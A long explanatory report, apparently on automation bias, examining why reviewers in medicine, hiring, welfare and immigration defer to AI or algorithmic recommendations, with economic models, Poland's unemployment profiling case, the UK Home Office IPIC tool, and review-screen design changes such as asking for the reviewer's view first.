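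CORA's citations appeared to make a large difference. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought that at least one source supported a wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought that none did. These groups are small, and the citations were not assigned at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been more likely to read a source as supporting it, although the researchers had asked them to judge persuasiveness and support separately.

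Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a trial called *Trust or Verify?* and described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The physicians worked through six invented patient cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors.

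NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians, about 70% of whom consulted ChatGPT. The group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower than the group with error-free ones. Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, puts the scores at 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions and about 14 points less for the other. He attributes the gap to using AI, but both groups could use it, so the gap measures the effect of the errors. He also concludes that training does not solve the problem. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course helped them.

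Physicians can also make too little use of AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. The trial used an older model, and it is unclear from the scores whether physicians rejected good answers or asked poor questions.

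A trial in real clinics found no sign that physicians deferred to a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's assessments with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is limited evidence against automation bias, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what physicians would have decided anyway, and the comparison did not test how they would have responded to wrong assessments.

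Wrong recommendations are harder to spot in hiring, because a biased tool may give a plausible reason for every rejection and the bias may appear only across many candidates. *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment cited in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), reports that biased recommendations from a language model altered people's hiring decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists with better gender fairness than the AI's, and more deliberation produced fairer lists. This suggests that employers might lose some gender fairness if their recruiters accepted the AI's list unchanged, but the comparison does not measure how often recruiters do so.

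### What weakens the effect

Shaw and Nave rewarded accuracy in an online experiment with 450 people. About half earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were not simply becoming more suspicious of it.

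Even with rewards and feedback, people followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers. The rewarded group answered 64.2% of questions correctly without the chatbot and 45.5% with a wrong chatbot answer available, compared with 42.4% and 30.7% in the control group. The rewards and feedback improved people's reasoning in general, but a wrong answer reduced the rewarded group's accuracy by at least as much as the control group's. Because the experiment combined rewards with feedback, it is unclear which of them helped. Few workplaces could copy the feedback, since a caseworker who refuses a grant does not find out seconds later whether the refusal was right.

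Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants $0.10 for a correct answer, took away $0.10 for a wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. They expected this to make people decline more often, and the AI to weaken this effect. In the experiment that reminded participants of the rule before each question, the share who declined rose from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The AI did not significantly weaken the effect, but people with access to it still answered nearly every question. Under the payment rule, they lost about six cents a question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without the AI.

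Expertise helps people reject wrong recommendations, but not reliably. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists did much better than beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but still misjudged more than half of those mammograms. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. It also reports that explanations do not consistently help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer, a pattern that CORA's citations fit.

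In the puzzle experiments, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to. A 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly make people follow wrong answers more often.

Applying the puzzle and trivia figures directly to trained staff is risky. Physicians gave up right answers in about 35% of the relevant cases, compared with a rough estimate of 60% for puzzles, and the experts in *EduPanel* seldom revised their ratings. Staff may also know the people in their files, and they often have to answer for mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission.

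On the other hand, the laboratory systems were wrong far more often than an organisation would tolerate. They gave wrong answers 30% of the time in the main part of the mammogram experiment, about half the time in the puzzles and nearly always in the film questions. Reviewers have less reason to stay alert when errors are rare, so staff might catch a smaller share of them than these participants did. An organisation would get better evidence than either argument provides by inserting known errors into its own queue and counting how many staff catch.

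### Is it rational to follow a system with a good record?

Shaw and Nave say surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. Their results support this, as people averaged about 51% correct with a chatbot that was wrong half the time and 46% without it. The dermatologists would have gained even more by always following CORA.

The participants studied by Marcoccia and colleagues had little way of knowing that the AI was nearly always wrong, which weakens the paper's argument that they cannot have been delegating sensibly. In the one experiment with financial stakes that measured confidence, people who had the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure, so their choices made sense given what they believed, but they trusted the AI far too much. Larger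 penalties alone might not fix this, because the problem was that people didn't know how reliable the AI was.

A system's record is also only an average, and a reviewer may have evidence about the particular case. Suppose the grants software is right 95% of the time, and a caseworker finds a payslip that contradicts the income figure it used. Suppose too that such contradictions appear in 60% of files with a wrong recommendation and 1% of files with a right one. Out of 10,000 files, 300 with a wrong recommendation and 95 with a right one would contain a contradiction, so the chance that this recommendation is wrong is 300 out of 395, or 76%. The software's good record is a reason to accept a recommendation when the caseworker has checked the file and found no contradiction, but it is not a reason to ignore the payslip.

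Suppose checking a recommendation costs £5 of staff time and catches an error in 3% of files. Each error caught then costs about £167. A wrongly refused heating grant probably does more harm than that, so the agency should want the check. But the caseworker spends the time and the applicant suffers the error, so skipping the check may make sense for the caseworker even when it is bad for everyone else.

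## How workload, targets and fear of blame shift the decision

How often reviewers skip a check depends partly on their employer, which sets the caseload, the deadlines and the consequences of disagreeing with the software. A 1997 paper by Aghion and Tirole contains a mathematical model of how such conditions move control from one person to another.

### The Aghion and Tirole model

A decider with formal authority and a proposer who advises her can carry out one of several projects or none. Neither initially knows the projects' value. The decider learns the value of every project with probability E, and the proposer does so with probability e. Otherwise, each learns nothing. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, which becomes increasingly burdensome.

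An informed decider picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the proposer is informed, he recommends the project he likes best. On average it is worth αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his interests match hers. She approves it because it is better for her than doing nothing, and choosing blindly could leave her with a disastrous project. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The proposer has real authority when he is informed and she is not. The probability of this is (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e is the probability that he is.

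If her effort costs her g(E), the decider's expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Raising E gains her B more often, but she gives up the eαB that she could have expected from simply approving. She stops where the net gain equals the cost of a little more effort, written g′(E):

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the decider likewise supervises more when she has more at stake, and less when the proposer works harder or shares more of her interests.

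Suppose that B is 1, α is 0.9 and effort costs E²/2, so that g′(E) is simply E. The condition becomes E = 1 − 0.9e. (Aghion and Tirole assume costs so steep that nobody ever becomes certain. E²/2 is not that steep, but E stays below 1 here anyway.)

| | Proposer seldom informed (e = 0.3) | Proposer usually informed (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Decider is informed and chooses | 73% | 14.5% |
| Decider approves the proposal uninformed | 8.1% | 81.2% |
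| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | 18.9% | 4.3% |
| Decider's payoff, after the cost of effort | 0.54 | 0.87 |

The decider has the same formal authority in both columns. With the better proposer, she looks into far fewer proposals and ends up better off, so she has good reason to give up control. But she also approves more proposals that she would have rejected if she had known more. These approvals rise from 0.8% to 8.1% of all decisions, if α is the chance that both people want the same project.

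### When the proposer is software

In the original model, the proposer puts in more effort, e, when he expects the decider to interfere less, so the decider can benefit from checking less closely. Software's e stays the same however often people overrule it. An organisation that stops checking its software therefore saves reviewers' time but does not get better proposals.

A scoring tool also usually returns a score for every file, including those it handles badly, whereas an uninformed proposer in the model admits that he knows nothing, because a random project could hurt him too. The tool therefore amounts to a proposer with an e of 1 and a lower α. If α is only 0.5, the decider in the example investigates half of the cases and the tool determines the other half. That is far more than the 8% for the proposer who shares her interests closely but seldom has anything to suggest. If the tool's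 proposals did more harm than good on average, an uninformed decider should reject them all.

For a human proposer, α mostly reflects what he wants, but for software it reflects accuracy and the aims somebody built in, for example through VioGén's cut-offs.

The biggest difference is that the decider in the model receives B herself, while a caseworker who reviews grant refusals does not receive the grant. If the caseworker feels only a fifth of the stake, E falls from 14.5% to 2.9% in the right-hand column, and the software's share of decisions rises from 81% to 92%. This calculation extends the model and the one-fifth is invented, but in most workplace review the reviewer feels less than the full stake.

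### Workload, deadlines and shared responsibility

Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. Each has a counterpart in work with AI.

Overload is the simplest of these pressures. If the decider has to supervise m proposers and her cost depends on her total effort, E in the example becomes (1 − αe)/m. With the weaker proposer, going from one proposer to five cuts E from 73% to 14.6%, almost exactly the level it reached with the much better proposer. A bank analyst who reviews alerts from one fraud model could lose as much control by taking on four more models as through a great improvement in the first. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result "real machine authority". In his slides, he asks what happens if people's judgement gets worse as they monitor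 more situations, and shows machine authority taking over from human oversight.

Aghion and Tirole find that, with human subordinates, an organisation of the best size always overloads its superiors somewhat. Overloaded superiors cannot interfere much, and subordinates who know this show more initiative. This argument does not apply to software, so the only remaining reason to overload reviewers is to save on their wages.

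Urgency favours approving without checking, because in this version of the model the decider starts checking only when the proposal arrives, and the project earns nothing until she finishes. If the expected time left to get an answer is always one hour, however long she has been checking, and we ignore interest, she approves at once unless the project would stay useful for more than α/(1 − α) hours. That is one hour if α is 0.5 and nine hours if α is 0.9. So a security analyst whose software recommends disconnecting a possibly infected computer has good reason to approve immediately, and more so as the software improves. Aghion and Tirole mention thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved and can then do little but accept it. A reviewer who first hears of a case when the recommendation appears is in much the same position.

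"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" lists lenient rules among the causes of subordinates' real authority, and comes closest to explaining them when it discusses reputation. A superior may let subordinates have their way in small matters, even when she knows better, to encourage initiative. An equivalent for AI is a rule that staff need not review blocked payments below £500. The software needs no encouragement, so the rule only saves time. Its threshold is based on what matters to the bank, though a blocked £400 payment might be a customer's rent.

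Performance measurement raises a subordinate's authority in two ways. Pay linked to results makes him work harder, and it makes the boss less worried about what he proposes. Aghion and Tirole cite an account of General Electric in the 1980s, when head office managed its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in its high-tech ones, where results were harder to measure. A company that tracks its chatbot's complaint rate may likewise stop reading the chatbot's conversations. That is risky if unhappy customers leave without complaining, but otherwise reasonable.

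In offices, however, the target often applies to the reviewer. A quota of cases per hour makes each minute of checking harder to spare. If it doubled the cost of effort in the example with the better proposer, E would halve to about 7%, and the proposer's share of decisions would rise to 88%.

Having several superiors can reduce checking because each relies on the others. With the weaker proposer, suppose two deciders split the benefit equally and investigate separately. Each is informed 27% of the time, and at least one of them 46% of the time, compared with 73% for a single decider. A company that has both its human resources department and the hiring manager approve an AI tool's rejections might therefore get less scrutiny than if one person had full responsibility. Aghion and Tirole note that the result can reverse if extra effort quickly becomes much harder for each person, because several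 people can then share work that one could not do alone. Superiors who want different things may also check more, since they don't trust each other's recommendations.

### Reviewers who know better and still approve

In the basic model, an informed decider always gets the project she wants. At work, someone who finds an error still has to act on it, which may mean writing a justification, answering a supervisor's questions and taking the blame if the change turns out badly.

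Aghion and Tirole consider a related case in which a subordinate starts a project without approval and the boss must pay to reverse it. She steps in only when leaving it alone would lose her more than that cost. If the decider in the example faced a similar cost and it exceeded B, she would never override the better proposer, however much she knew. She would investigate only 5% of cases, because he might have nothing to propose. All of his proposals would stand, and they make up 95% of decisions, compared with the 81% that she approved uninformed before.

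Fear of blame can push people to accept the software's answer when wrongly overriding it brings more blame than wrongly accepting it. Suppose a caseworker expects 10 points of blame for wrongly overriding the software but only 2 for wrongly accepting its answer, because the software made the same mistake. If the caseworker is 70% sure that the software is wrong, the expected blame is 3 points for overriding and 1.4 for accepting. Overriding carries less expected blame only when the caseworker is more than 83% sure.

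Making staff more accountable could make them more or less likely to follow wrong advice, depending on what they have to answer for. Earlier research found that people follow wrong advice less when they have to answer for accuracy. A caseworker who has to answer mainly for departing from the software has an incentive to follow it even when it is wrong.

### Choosing a less reliable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give authority to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but a reliable AI can make people stop trying, and the organisation may need the person to put effort into finding out which option is best. When it does, it is more likely to give that person the decision, spend less on making the AI reliable, and adopt an AI that may be biased.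 Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the risk that people stop trying as falling asleep at the wheel.

A simplified calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how better software can make results worse. Suppose the software settles a share r of cases correctly, and the person cannot tell in advance which ones. Effort pays off only in the remaining cases, so the person's chance of getting each of those right is 0.8 × (1 − r). The overall share of correct decisions is:

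r + (1 − r) × 0.8 × (1 − r)

Without software, the person gets 80% of cases right. With software that settles 40% of cases, overall accuracy drops to 69% because the person tries much less. The software has to settle 75% of cases to bring accuracy back to 80%, and when it settles 90%, accuracy reaches 91%.

The result depends on how sharply effort falls. When the grants system's error rate dropped from 5% to 1% in the earlier example, caseworkers checked less but still let fewer errors through. Athey and colleagues' paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of real staff, so it can't show which pattern is more common.

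A benefits office would also find it hard to defend deliberately using a weaker tool, because its mistakes would harm applicants. The office could instead require caseworkers to record their own judgement before they see the software's output, which keeps their effort worthwhile without making the software worse.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland's job centres faced several of these pressures at once. From 27 May 2014 to 15 June 2019, they used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, with different rights to help (Flaszyńska, 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*).

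The decision formally belonged to the job centre. An act of March 2014 required it to give each newly registered person the profile that suited their needs. A ministerial regulation in May required it to analyse the person's situation, considering how far they were from the labour market and how ready they were to work. Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), a judgment of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, quotes both texts and describes the ministry's handbook on how staff should conduct the interview, react to answers and resolve doubts.

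The software used 24 items of information. Eight came from registration, and clerks entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. In one example from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. A formula the ministry kept secret turned the answers into a score and the score into a profile. People in the first profile seemed likely to find work with little help. Those in the second could apply for the widest range of support. The third was for people with serious difficulties, and local offices had little to offer them. Anyone who refused profiling lost their status as unemployed.

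The ministry had tuned the formula to place about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. As with VioGén, the people who set the cut-offs had determined much of the outcome before any interview.

AlgorithmWatch reports that the ministry wanted the tool to advise and staff to have the final say, but also wanted offices to decide more uniformly. These aims conflict whenever a clerk disagrees with the software. Clerks could refuse its profile, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, and a later count put corrections at under 4%. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The software prompted clerks for a justification only when they departed from its profile, so agreeing was quicker as well as safer.

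Honest agreement probably does not explain such a low rate. In a ministry survey of 327 job centres in spring 2016, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21.4% were unsure. Flaszyńska reports that 87.8% thought the help available within each profile was unsuitable. These are the views of offices, and individual clerks may have differed, but some people clearly accepted the tool's answers without thinking well of it.

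In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) use interviews, documents and statistics to examine why critics of the tool seldom overrode it. They conclude that reluctance to override depends on the context. The factors they examine include an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance of staff, local management, working conditions and differences in how clerks saw their responsibility.

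They also found that some clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it. Clerks could influence the profile through the answers entered in the interview, as officers can in VioGén, so the override rate of just under 1% understates how much clerks decided. Slides by NERI (2026) on employment services in Denmark, France, Ireland and Slovenia similarly describe staff preserving their discretion by how they manage and interpret information.

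The unemployed had some influence too. Flaszyńska writes that the questionnaire circulated on the internet and that some people gave answers that would put them in the third profile so that the office would lose interest in them. Many had registered mainly for health insurance.

Targets may have given clerks another reason to leave a profile alone. Staff in offices with high job-placement rates earned bonuses, and they were so poorly paid that they often regarded the bonus as a fourteenth month's salary. Flaszyńska says the bonuses drew attention towards people who were easy to place. A clerk who moved someone with serious difficulties from the third profile to the second would have created more work and perhaps lowered the office's rate. She does not show that clerks reasoned this way, but under the model they had very little to gain from correcting that error.

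Offices used the same software differently. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively decided in many areas, while in others its profile was just one part of a broader assessment. Some offices adjusted profiles to what the unemployed person wanted. Since the law and the formula were the same everywhere, this variation is a good reason to think that local management matters. But the offices also differed in their clients and local job markets, which could explain some of the variation.

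Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on clerks into policy, organisational, professional and technological factors. She argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on automation and neglected their working conditions. The Polish evidence supports looking at both, but it cannot show how much each contributed, because a clerk who accepted a profile for lack of time leaves the same record as one who trusted the computer.

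A court ruling brought the scheme down, not the clerks' behaviour. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing among other things that people needed a proper way to appeal. In its defence, the ministry described a profile as the result of matching a person's answers to a fixed pattern. That description leaves little room for the clerk's judgement, which the regulation seemed to call for. In June 2018, the Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister set the rules for profiling, because the use of personal data required rules in an act of parliament. It accepted the absence of a separate appeal and left the provision in force for another 12 months.

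Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019. The interview questionnaire stayed in the software as an optional aid, and the formula for its two scales did not change. Offices no longer had to produce a score, and they could offer anyone any form of help the law provided. In effect, the tool moved from recommend mode to assist mode.

### What employers could change

The Polish case and the model both suggest starting with the time a proper check takes, which an office can use to work out a case limit. If checking a grant file takes 12 minutes, the invented northern office needs 2,000 hours a year for its 10,000 recommendations, more than one full-time job. With only half a post for this work, staff would have to approve most files unread, whatever the office's policy requires.

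But a case limit may achieve less than managers hope. With the better proposer in the example, the decider investigates only 14.5% of cases even when she has no other work. Making effort half as burdensome doubles this to 29%, but the proposer still determines 67% of decisions. To get reviewers to check more, an employer would have to give them a larger stake in finding errors or require full checks of particular cases.

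Removing speed targets would make it easier for reviewers to check cases carefully, but some employers need to clear a backlog, and delays hurt applicants too. An office could replace each person's cases-per-hour target with a target for its overall waiting time. Managers could then respond to a backlog by adding staff, but they could also informally pressure individual reviewers to work faster, which would bring the problem back.

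Organisations could protect people who override by adopting a rule that nobody faces discipline for a reasoned override made in good faith, even if it proves wrong. Because blame is lopsided, supervisors should also question accepted recommendations as often as overridden ones. This would catch careless overrides too. In the northern office, only 75 of 200 overrides were right, so encouraging staff to override more would not necessarily have helped applicants.

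AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare in eight countries, recommends involving caseworkers in the design of these systems, which rarely happens. They could say how long a check takes and which of the listed answers never fit. Green (2022) would require an agency to support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence and win democratic approval before adopting an algorithm. Under that rule, a Polish ministry would have had to show beforehand that clerks with their usual caseloads could spot a wrong profile.

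None of these studies tests a case limit, the removal of a speed target or protection for people who override. The economic papers are theoretical, and the Polish researchers studied offices without changing their conditions. The end of profiling did not provide a test either, because every office stopped on the same day, leaving no comparison group. In the puzzle experiments, a 30-second limit did not clearly increase deference. That is slight evidence against the idea that time pressure alone causes deference, although 30 seconds on a puzzle is very different from a year of full queues.

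An agency with many offices could run the missing test itself by halving the caseload in randomly chosen offices, leaving the others as they are, and putting the same seeded cases into both groups' queues. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 15% to 30%, it would need about 120 seeded cases in each group, or more if each caseworker reviewed several of them.

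## How the review step favours acceptance, and what redesign achieves

In Poland's job centres, clerks had to justify a profile only when they changed it, so accepting it was always quicker. That rule was one of several choices that designers of review screens make, and few of these choices would appear in an AI decision inventory.

### The parts of a review step

At the invented heating-grants agency, a caseworker opens a file, sees the software's recommendation and accepts or rejects it. The table shows how six features of that screen can favour acceptance, and gives a more balanced alternative for each.

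| Feature | Version that favours acceptance | More even version |
|---|---|---|
| What appears first | The recommendation, above the application | The application; the recommendation follows once the caseworker has recorded a view |
| Default | "Accept" is already selected | Nothing is selected |
| Effort | One click to accept, four screens to reject | The same number of steps for both |
| Reasons | Only for rejecting | For both answers |
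| Time to change the answer | Short after accepting, long after rejecting | The same for both |
| Options | Approve or refuse | Also "ask for evidence" and "refer to a colleague" |

If refusals go out after 48 hours unless a reviewer responds, that default puts them in automate mode with a monitor, even if the agency's inventory lists a different mode.

An option missing from a review screen is easy to overlook because nobody can select it. For example, a caseworker who can only approve or refuse cannot record that the file lacks a payslip. In the film-question experiments, people with AI advice almost stopped declining to answer, although they were free to. Without that option on the screen, they could not have declined at all.

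When rejecting an AI recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, the people who disagree most often lose the most time. Suppose rejecting takes three minutes longer than accepting. A caseworker with 40 files a day loses six minutes by rejecting two recommendations and 24 minutes by rejecting eight. If the office measures files per hour, a caseworker who rejects eight looks slower than one who rejects two, even if all eight rejections were right.

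Still, an agency has good reasons to ask staff why they rejected a recommendation. It can learn from their explanations where its software goes wrong, and having to explain discourages careless overrides, which were common in the northern office. A rule that asks more of staff who reject a recommendation than of those who accept it does not necessarily mean that anyone wanted staff to agree.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

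The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next immigration action to consider. The data protection regulator ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) quotes the ministry's description of the tool. IPIC applies "business rules" that include or exclude records meeting certain conditions. Managers can narrow the pool of records, and the results appear in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The rules, like VioGén's weighted sum, are not machine learning.

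In October 2023, somebody asked the Home Office for IPIC's training materials and for details of what caseworkers see when it makes a recommendation. The ministry refused, arguing that migrants could use the information to evade immigration controls. It released redacted user guides on 1 October 2024, after the ICO formally demanded a response to its investigation.

Privacy International, a campaign group, had spent a year requesting these documents. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The group asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from simply accepting the recommendations.

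The second rule favours acceptance. An official who has doubts about a rejection, or a supervisor who disagrees with it, has more time to change it to an acceptance than an official has to withdraw an acceptance. There may be an innocent explanation, since staff act on accepted recommendations and changing the record afterwards could make it misleading.

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only recommends actions and that caseworkers always make the final decision. It said it encouraged staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and had no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also checks a random sample from its data and rules each year.

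The absence of acceptance targets addresses only part of the criticism, because a team may still have a target for the number of cases it finishes, and that alone would make the quicker answer attractive.

The ministry's best point is that an accepted action doesn't take effect until a member of staff also enters it in the main casework system. This gives staff another chance to notice a mistake. It also means that rejecting could be less work overall, since an official who rejects only has to write a reason. But if the second step is only copying, it adds work without adding scrutiny. Timing both routes from start to finish would show which takes longer, but the notice gives no such times.

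The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should prioritise. But the Home Office also said that accepting a recommendation means "the immigration action is appropriate", which goes further than agreeing to prioritise a case. Privacy International found references in the training materials to recommendations on bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens can obtain the right to stay. The Home Office denied using the rules to decide bail conditions or impose removal directions.

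The ICO sided with the Home Office in November 2024, accepting that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and disagreeing that the training guide pointed to wider use. However, it was deciding whether the ministry could keep parts of the documents secret. It relied on the ministry's explanation and the user guides, and cited no evidence of how staff behave. The notice therefore shows what the Home Office says officials are supposed to do, but is weak evidence that they do it.

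Privacy International complained to the same regulator on 18 August 2025, this time about data protection. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the 94-page complaint describes "design nudges" that lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* also blames unclear and inconsistent guidance to caseworkers. The group asked for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office processing personal data with IPIC and a second tool. Its case page still showed no outcome in March 2026.

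The second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, is used for people who wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. It calculates a "harm score" that determines the minimum time a person must wear the tag. At quarterly reviews, it recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a portable device that prompts them for biometric information several times a day. The Home Office used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

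Both recommendations keep the person under electronic monitoring. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) lists three disclosed review forms. Their titles cover maintaining monitoring, people already on the other device and people suitable for it, but none mentions ending monitoring. Officials may be able to end monitoring in another way, but the tool, as Computer Weekly describes it, does not recommend ending it.

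Neither the ICO's notice nor Privacy International's account of the manuals gives an acceptance rate for IPIC. The system evidently stores officials' answers, since they can go back and change them, so the Home Office could calculate the rate without a new study. Comparing the rate between teams or types of recommendation would show where to look for deference. The manuals show that the screen makes one answer easier to give, but without published figures the size of the effect is unknown.

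### Authority through the list of options

A person can choose freely from a list of options and never learn what was left out, whereas someone reviewing a single recommendation at least knows what they are accepting or rejecting.

Suppose software reduces 40 possible suppliers to a shortlist of three, and a purchasing manager chooses one. She signs every contract and never rejects a recommendation, so there is no override rate to calculate. A blind first judgement can still measure the shortlist's influence. For 100 purchases, she writes down her favourite supplier before seeing the shortlist. Her favourite is missing from the shortlist in 30 of them, and in 27 of those she chooses from the shortlist anyway. The shortlist has changed 27 of the 100 decisions, although she would describe all of them as her own.

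It may have improved some of them by including suppliers she did not know about. *Behavioural feasible set* lists this wider choice among the main attractions of AI in management, along with sorting incoming cases, summarising long material and testing ideas.

The paper is mainly about who controls the system that picks the options. Many companies rent a language model that the vendor has already trained towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. The vendor sets these values, the company writes the instructions, and the manager asks the questions. The company can change its instructions, but not the vendor's training. The paper uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations still available.

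The paper describes this range with a distance. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between options A and B many times, with neutral wording, and it recommends B with probability p. Different wording or circumstances will change that probability, but only within a limit, κ (kappa), on how far the answers can move from the neutral starting point. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For the model to start favouring A, κ must be at least:

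½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

If the model recommends B in 90% of neutral runs, the minimum is about 0.51. It rises to 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. On this scale, the model is therefore more than five times as hard to move away from B at 99.9% as at 90%.

Nobody outside the vendor can observe κ directly, so a tester has to infer it by pressing the model to see whether its answer changes. The formula therefore mostly restates the model's behaviour in a convenient unit. The paper presents these thresholds as diagnostic tools and does not claim that vendors set such a limit explicitly.

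The experiments used OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment training. The models chose between two options in each of 20 scenarios, under pressures such as a crisis or strong competition that could justify a different answer. Alignment made Llama substantially less able to change its recommendation, and the two commercial models were at least as rigid. In a second task, the models ranked a company's stakeholders. Alignment changed whose interests came first but did not make the ranking more balanced.

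The comparison between the two versions of Llama is the stronger evidence, because the difference between them is alignment. For GPT and Claude, the same rigidity only suggests a limit set by the vendor. No managers took part, so the experiments do not show how many would have followed the recommendations. A manager could also ignore the recommendation and ask the model for the best case for option A, which the experiments' forced choice between two options does not allow.

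Some rigidity is useful. Most companies would be glad if a model refused to recommend skipping a safety check to stay ahead of a competitor. The paper accepts that safety and flexibility are subject to the same limit. Before letting managers rely on a system, a company could find out where it is rigid by testing it on pairs of cases for which company policy requires opposite answers. If the system's answer never changes, the "framing" row of the inventory should name the vendor as well as the company's committee.

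### Asking for the reviewer's view first

The most direct change to a review screen is to require reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

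This change gave the radiologists more control without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They also found the AI's advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. An office that introduces this design might therefore need a separate rule for referring disagreements to someone else.

People who record their own view first do not always keep it. The dermatology physicians who used CORA answered every question before seeing its answer, yet they gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so it is unclear whether the physicians would have given up more if they had.

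The radiologists did not take longer when they had to commit to a judgement first, presumably because they had to study the X-ray either way. But an office whose staff now approve files unread would need extra staff time to read them. At 12 minutes a file, blind judgements on the northern office's 2,000 recommended refusals would take 400 hours a year, a fifth of the time needed for a full check of every file. Limiting the rule to refusals would protect the applicants with most to lose, but would not catch wrong approvals.

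### Making quick agreement harder

Designers can interrupt quick agreement in other ways. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and doctors have long used versions of them, such as checklists and a pause before a final diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people who chose changes to meals with advice from a simulated AI. One design showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another asked for the person's own decision first, and the third made people wait before the suggestion appeared. They compared these with two ordinary designs that explained the AI's suggestion, and with no AI.

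People followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing designs than with the explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped other people, so they may do least for the reviewers most inclined to agree without checking.

The unpopularity matters because an employer can't make staff think while they wait, even if it can make them use a screen they dislike. A 30-second delay on each of the northern office's 10,000 recommendations would add 83 hours of waiting a year, which caseworkers could spend reading email. Showing advice only on request made little difference in the film-question experiments.

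Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, went further and removed the recommendation. In their first two experiments, people making nutrition decisions saw a recommendation and an explanation, either before or after making their own choice. They made better decisions than people without help but learned nothing from it. In the third, participants saw only an explanation and had to reach their own conclusion. They made better decisions and also learned.

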